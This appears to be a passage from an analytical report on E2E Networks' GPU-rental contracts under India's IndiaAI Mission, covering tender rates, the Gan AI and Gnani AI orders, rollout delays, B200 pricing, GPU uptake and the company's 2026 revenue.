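On 30 May 2025, the day of the second-round results, the government chose three more start-ups to build foundation models. Two of them became E2E's customers. Gan AI planned a 70-billion-parameter model for turning text into speech, and Gnani AI a 14-billion-parameter voice model that would work in several languages. (Parameters are the numerical values that a model learns in training.)

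The first order came three months later. IIFL Capital's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025) reported that the order was for 1,024 H200 GPUs in 128 servers, for Gan AI to use for 12 months, at ₹88.02 crore. E2E had to connect the servers by InfiniBand, a fast network that lets many machines train one model together.

The price follows from the tender. NxtGen's twelve-month L1 rate for an H200 server was ₹785 an hour, or ₹98.125 per GPU. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs running for all 8,760 hours of a year cost ₹88.02 crore. E2E had matched the rate of NxtGen, its rival, and received nothing extra for the network under the contract.

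At that rate each GPU earns about ₹8.6 lakh a year. E2E spreads the price of an H200, roughly ₹30 lakh, over six years, or ₹5 lakh a year. This leaves ₹3.6 lakh a year per GPU for electricity, data-centre space, staff and interest. An investor on the November call thought the pricing of E2E's Mission work looked low. In April Dua had expected the work to earn close to E2E's usual margin, but he now said the company would know only after the projects were running.

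### Why Gnani AI's hours cost more

E2E announced the Gnani order on 2 September. It was twice as large by value, at about ₹177 crore for a mix of H100s and H200s over 360 days. JM Financial Services' *E2E Networks jumps after receiving order worth Rs 177-cr from MeitY* (2025) gave the total as 12,994,560 GPU-hours. That works out to exactly 1,504 GPUs for 360 days (8,640 hours), at an average of about ₹136.21 per GPU-hour.

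This is 39% more than Gan AI's rate. It is also higher than the twelve-month L1 rates for both chips in the SXM versions that the order specified. The network cannot explain the difference, because both orders included InfiniBand. The table compares other possible explanations with the server rates. It uses second-round rates for on-demand and one-month bookings, and first-round rates for longer ones. E2E had 716 H100s on the panel.

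| Basis of the price | H200, per GPU-hour | H100, per GPU-hour | Could a mixture average ₹136.21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | ₹140.63 | ₹153.00 | No, both cost more |
| One month | ₹137.50 | ₹134.10 | Yes |
| Six months | ₹118.13 | ₹139.00 | Only with about 1,300 H100s |
| Twelve months | ₹98.13 | ₹130.00 | No, both cost less |
| Twelve months plus 18% tax | ₹115.79 | ₹153.40 | Only with about 820 H100s |

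IndiaAI probably priced the Gnani order as twelve consecutive monthly bookings, because only the one-month rates fit the number of GPUs E2E had. At those rates, for example, 1,024 H200s and 480 H100s would cost ₹177.3 crore, although the actual split is not public. The contract's length also supports this, since 360 days is twelve 30-day months, while Gan AI's price is for a 365-day year.

The result also suggests that Cyfuture's price cut lowered E2E's revenue. At E2E's own one-month H100 rate of ₹149, no mix of the two chips could cost as little as ₹136, so E2E must have accepted Cyfuture's ₹134.10. For 480 H100s, the difference comes to about ₹6 crore over the order.

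Monthly pricing more than made up for this. At twelve-month rates, the same example would have cost about ₹141 crore, or ₹36 crore less. It is unclear why Gnani AI, or the government on its behalf, did not book for a year. One possible reason is that a monthly booking would be easier to reduce if the project needed fewer GPUs than planned.

### From "immediate" allocation to January

Angel One reported that the Gnani order called for "immediate allocation", and IIFL Capital reported the same of Gan AI's. E2E seemed ready, because its Chennai site, which probably housed the new H200s, had gone live on 1 August. But on the November call, Dua said neither order had started and E2E was still in advanced discussions with IndiaAI and both customers.

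The wait cost E2E revenue because it had turned away long-term customers to keep capacity free for the two orders. The orders covered 2,528 GPUs, or 84% of its listed H100s and H200s, and would bring in about ₹22 crore a month. Dua described a "holding pattern" in which the company could accept only short bookings. In the quarter to September, paying customers used 35–40% of E2E's capacity, and the company lost ₹13.5 crore on revenue of ₹43.8 crore.

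E2E Networks had begun work for Gnani AI by 4 December, when it told investors in its *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2025) that the entire allocation would be live by mid-January. E2E missed that date, and on 16 January Dua said in its *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that he expected most of the Mission workloads to go live around the end of the month. He called their contribution to the December quarter "muted".

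Even without them, E2E's revenue rose to ₹70 crore in that quarter, most of it from customers outside the Mission, and utilisation reached 60–65% by the end of December. Dua also said that IndiaAI was switching from quarterly to monthly payments, which would shorten E2E's wait for its money once the work was running.

The orders do not seem to have been running in full by the end of January either. In E2E Networks' *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in April, Dua said government business made up no more than 35–40% of revenue in the quarter to March. That is at most ₹38 crore, while the two orders would have brought in about ₹66 crore if they had run in full all quarter.

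Dua attributed the shortfall to demand. He said E2E had supplied as many GPUs as the start-ups required and had "not insisted" that they take the rest, which it was happy to sell to others. If so, the ₹265 crore in orders that E2E had announced was closer to a maximum than to guaranteed income.

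## Prices, contracts and demand in 2026

Nine companies passed the technical stage of IndiaAI's fourth round. E2E, Tata Communications, Netmagic, Yotta, Cyfuture and Sify were already on the panel, while Paradigmit, RackBank and UrsaCompute were new. Yotta proposed 17,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs, a newer version of the B200.

In the letters of intent issued that April, the L1 rate for a single B200 fell from ₹323 to ₹290.70 an hour. telecomlive reported that the rate for an eight-GPU server fell from ₹2,584 to ₹2,325.60. Both cuts are exactly 10%, like those Cyfuture had made to E2E's rates a year earlier. Cyfuture may have made these cuts too, but the L1 bidder's name is not public.

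At the new rate, a B200 server costs about ₹16.7 lakh for a 30-day month. A start-up with the full 40% subsidy pays ₹10 lakh of that, ₹1.1 lakh less than before.

The cut affected Yotta most, because it owned all 8,192 B200s on IndiaAI's published panel list. If Yotta accepted the new rate and rented out all of them on demand for a year, it would earn ₹232 crore less. The tender banned bidders from raising rates, so nobody could have bid more than ₹323 for a B200. The B300 had no earlier rate, which may be one reason Yotta offered it.

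### What E2E gained from the round

It is unclear how many GPUs E2E offered or whether it matched the lowest (L1) rates. Parameter, a technology news site, reported that companies receiving a letter of intent had to match the lowest bid and supply at least 1,000 compute units within six months. E2E could have met the supply requirement with its own B200s. It put 1,024 into service in May and expected another 1,024 later in the year.

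There is little sign that E2E committed its new B200s to the Mission. IndiaAI lists no B200s for E2E, although its list probably predates the April letters. On E2E's April call, Tarun Dua said the company had not closed any deals for the new GPUs. When an investor asked again in July, Dua replied that E2E was still working with customers and would know more in a couple of weeks (E2E Networks, *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). At the end of August, E2E signed a contract through June 2029 for the first 1,024. The 3,401 GPUs from earlier rounds are therefore the only ones it is known to have on the panel.

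### Why suppliers wanted longer contracts

Unnamed executives at some of the qualified bidders doubted that suppliers could sustain the B200 rate. They complained of rising memory costs, the weaker rupee and contracts too short to justify large investments. Parameter added that import duties could raise the cost of advanced chips by 25–30%.

Dua confirmed part of this in July, saying that more expensive memory had raised hardware prices, more for ordinary servers than for GPUs, and that E2E had raised its own prices partly for this reason. Judging by Parameter's conversions, the rupee had also fallen from about 86.5 to the dollar in early 2025 to about 93, so a GPU at the same dollar price would cost about 7.5% more in rupees.

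The complaint about contract length is stronger than the one about price. The longest booking in the first-round tender was twelve months, while E2E spreads the cost of a GPU over six years. Gan AI's one-year order brings in about 29% of the price of each H200, before running costs. E2E then has to find another customer for the remaining years, when the H200s will be competing with newer chips.

The B200 has the same problem. In July, E2E owed about ₹450 crore that it had borrowed to buy its first 1,024 B200s. That is about ₹44 lakh per GPU, and the full price was probably higher. A B200 rented at ₹290.70 an hour earns ₹25.5 lakh in a fully booked year, which is not enough to repay even the loan.

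But the B200 rate itself, ₹290.70 an hour, looks better for suppliers than the H200 rate they had accepted in 2025. An H200 at ₹140 an hour can earn 41% of its purchase price in a year. A B200 would give a worse return only if it cost more than ₹62 lakh.

Suppliers gave up the chance to charge more elsewhere. An analyst on the April call said spot prices for the H100 had risen by 25–30%, and Dua agreed that E2E was seeing this. The Mission's H100 rate could not rise with spot prices. By July, some of E2E's commercial customers were asking for one- to three-year contracts to protect themselves from further increases.

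The government held the tender to secure low prices. In 2025, MeitY told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it was "democratizing access to AI infrastructure". Parameter put GPU costs at 40–60% of an early-stage company's technical budget, so a fixed low rate with no charge for data transfers could make a large difference.

Three-year bookings would have suited suppliers but been unsuitable for many of these users. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that such commitments made capacity easier to obtain, but that start-ups found it difficult to forecast their demand.

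### Idle GPUs and waiting start-ups

By October 2026, officials were worried about having too few users. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one told Business Standard (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the same newspaper reported that Indian companies were waiting three to six months for GPUs.

Government figures from August seem to support the officials. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours (9.318 million) for 237 projects. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough to use an eight-GPU server for nearly seven months. The sanctioned hours are 2.4% of the roughly 3,949 lakh hours that all 45,081 GPUs on the panel would supply if they ran for a year.

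This percentage greatly understates demand because it leaves out the foundation models. The government's answer listed those 20 proposals separately, and the size of E2E's orders confirms that the total excludes them. Gnani AI's order alone was for about 130 lakh GPU-hours, more than all 237 projects combined, and Gan AI's was for another 90 lakh.

The share of GPUs assigned to users is a better measure. Around the end of 2025, the compute portal showed 21,986 GPUs assigned to AI workloads, or 57.6% of the 38,183 then on the panel. Actual use was probably lower, since neither of E2E's two large orders was running in November 2025.

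It is also unclear how many of the 45,081 GPUs are running. The installed count was just over 17,300 in June 2025 and must have grown since. Even against that older count, the 237 projects' hours would be only about 6% of a year's supply, so smaller users were taking up very little of the capacity.

The start-ups' complaints contradict this less directly than they first appear to. Ashish Taneja of growX ventures and Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, described waiting three or four months for GPU cards to arrive, which is different from waiting to rent one in the cloud. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments company Juspay, said GPU allocations were hard to get and suppliers had promised delivery in three to six months. Juspay is an established company spending its own money rather than a small start-up that needs a subsidy.

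Agarwalla's account suggests why start-ups might ignore the Mission. Many receive free cloud credits that cover their computing in the first year, so a 40% subsidy is not very attractive to them.

The panel's hardware may also be the wrong kind for some users. About 8,200 of the listed chips, or 18%, are not made by Nvidia, and most of those are Google's Trillium TPUs. Dua said in April that testing and debugging AI software on a new type of chip was itself a large expense. A start-up could therefore fail to find an Nvidia B200 while other chips on the panel sat unused.

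E2E had little idle capacity by then. It put overall utilisation at about 80% in March, and in July Dua said utilisation was "pretty much at maximum level compared to any previous quarter". The shortage of users that officials described must have been mainly at other suppliers.

### Selling abroad

The officials first responded by encouraging suppliers to sell to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. One official said that the industry had asked for this and that the government had agreed so suppliers could stay profitable until Indian demand grew.

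The permission changed little for E2E, since customers outside India already provided 35–37% of its revenue in the quarter to March 2026. It probably matters more to suppliers that had kept GPUs free for the Mission.

Suppliers have reason to charge foreign customers more than the L1 rates because those rates are below the market price. One official said that companies could not offer the L1 rates abroad because the government subsidises them, but the subsidy lowers only what the user pays.

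### Five years of GPU time

The second, larger response is a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, in which the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and distribute it to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. An official told Business Standard that this would give suppliers the "right valuation" for their GPUs and help them attract investors.

Until now, IndiaAI has paid only towards GPU-hours that someone used. Under the new terms, the government carries the risk that demand falls short. Using 10,000 GPUs for five years comes to 438 million GPU-hours, and the table shows what they would cost at existing on-demand or average rates.

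| Rate per GPU-hour | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| ₹57 (Intel Gaudi 2) | ₹2,497 crore |
| ₹115 (average L1 rate) | ₹5,037 crore |
| ₹168 (AMD MI300X) | ₹7,358 crore |
| ₹290.70 (Nvidia B200) | ₹12,733 crore |

The purchase would exceed the Mission's computing allocation of ₹4,563 crore at the average rate, and the entire Mission's budget at the B200 rate. A five-year commitment should earn a large discount, and users may still pay part of the bill, but the government would probably need more money or cheaper chips.

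If users took only half of the hours at ₹115 and still paid 60% of the price, the government would pay ₹1,007 crore in subsidies under the old terms. Under the new terms, it would pay suppliers ₹5,037 crore and recover ₹1,511 crore from users, for a net cost of ₹3,526 crore.

The government would also bear the risk of falling prices. If it fixed the rate for five years and GPUs became much cheaper in the second, it would overpay for the remaining three. If prices rose, as they did in 2026, it would pay less than the market rate. The supplier would still have to buy the GPUs, get them running and cover any increase in its own costs.

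Five years is most of a GPU's useful life, so the purchase almost completely resolves the complaint about contract length. It also leaves the government in much the same position as if it had bought the machines. The plan is hard to justify on current demand alone, because the same officials said uptake was too low.

On 12 October, officials still described the purchase as a future step. They did not name any bidders, and E2E has not said publicly whether it is bidding.

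### Who paid E2E in 2026

E2E's revenue more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and most of the growth came from business outside the IndiaAI Mission. The figures below come from E2E's investor calls and from Free Press Journal's *E2E Networks Q2 FY27 revenue jumps to ₹2,238 Mn*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Net profit | Share from IndiaAI | Share from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
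| January–March | ₹95.6 crore | ₹6.4 crore | At most 35–40% (all government work) | 35–37% |
| April–June | ₹156.8 crore | ₹43.9 crore | 20–21% | About 37% |
| July–September | ₹223.8 crore | ₹72.7 crore | Not known | Not known |

Dua gave the 20–21% figure in July for "the previous quarter", in reply to a question about April to June. If he meant April to June, IndiaAI brought in about ₹32 crore, roughly half of what the Gan AI and Gnani AI orders would have earned at full scale. Other customers would then have paid E2E about ₹125 crore and accounted for all of its growth since the January to March quarter. If he meant January to March, IndiaAI brought in only about ₹20 crore.

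Dua attributed the growth mainly to new capacity and higher utilisation, and said price increases had made only a moderate difference. That is plausible for April to June, when the first B200s went into service. The cause of the next quarter's growth is less clear. Quartr's *E2E Networks Q2 26/27 earnings summary* (2026) put the number of live GPUs at about 5,100 at the end of September, the same as in July, yet revenue rose by 43%. The B200s ran for the whole quarter, compared with about half of the previous one, but E2E also raised its prices in July.

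The August contract was much larger than anything E2E had received from IndiaAI. Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet* (2026) reported that an unnamed "sovereign AI company" in India would pay about ₹1,000 crore for Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200) and related services until June 2029. The binding term sheet moved the GPUs E2E had deployed in May from pay-as-you-go use to a long-term commitment.

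If the contract covers those 1,024 B200s from September, the customer is paying about ₹394 per GPU-hour, including the related services. This is 35% more than the Mission's on-demand rate, even though long commitments usually come with a discount. The price suggests that E2E made this sale outside the panel's terms, though the customer may still have government support for its work.

The term sheet averages about ₹353 crore a year, roughly the minimum Dua had once hoped to earn from the whole Mission.

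E2E also added a foreign contract. Yadav reported in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* that a foundation model developer outside India had committed to pay $14.63 million over 36 months, according to a stock exchange filing of 28 November. That is about ₹45 crore a year, roughly half the annual value of Gan AI's order, but the commitment lasts three times as long.

On 2 November E2E launched Blaze, a worldwide service that charges customers by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, rather than by the GPU-hour. Hart (2026), in *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service*, reported that Blaze ran on the 1,024-GPU Blackwell cluster and that E2E was adding B300s. The sovereign AI customer may therefore be using only part of the cluster, in which case it is paying even more than ₹394 for each GPU-hour.
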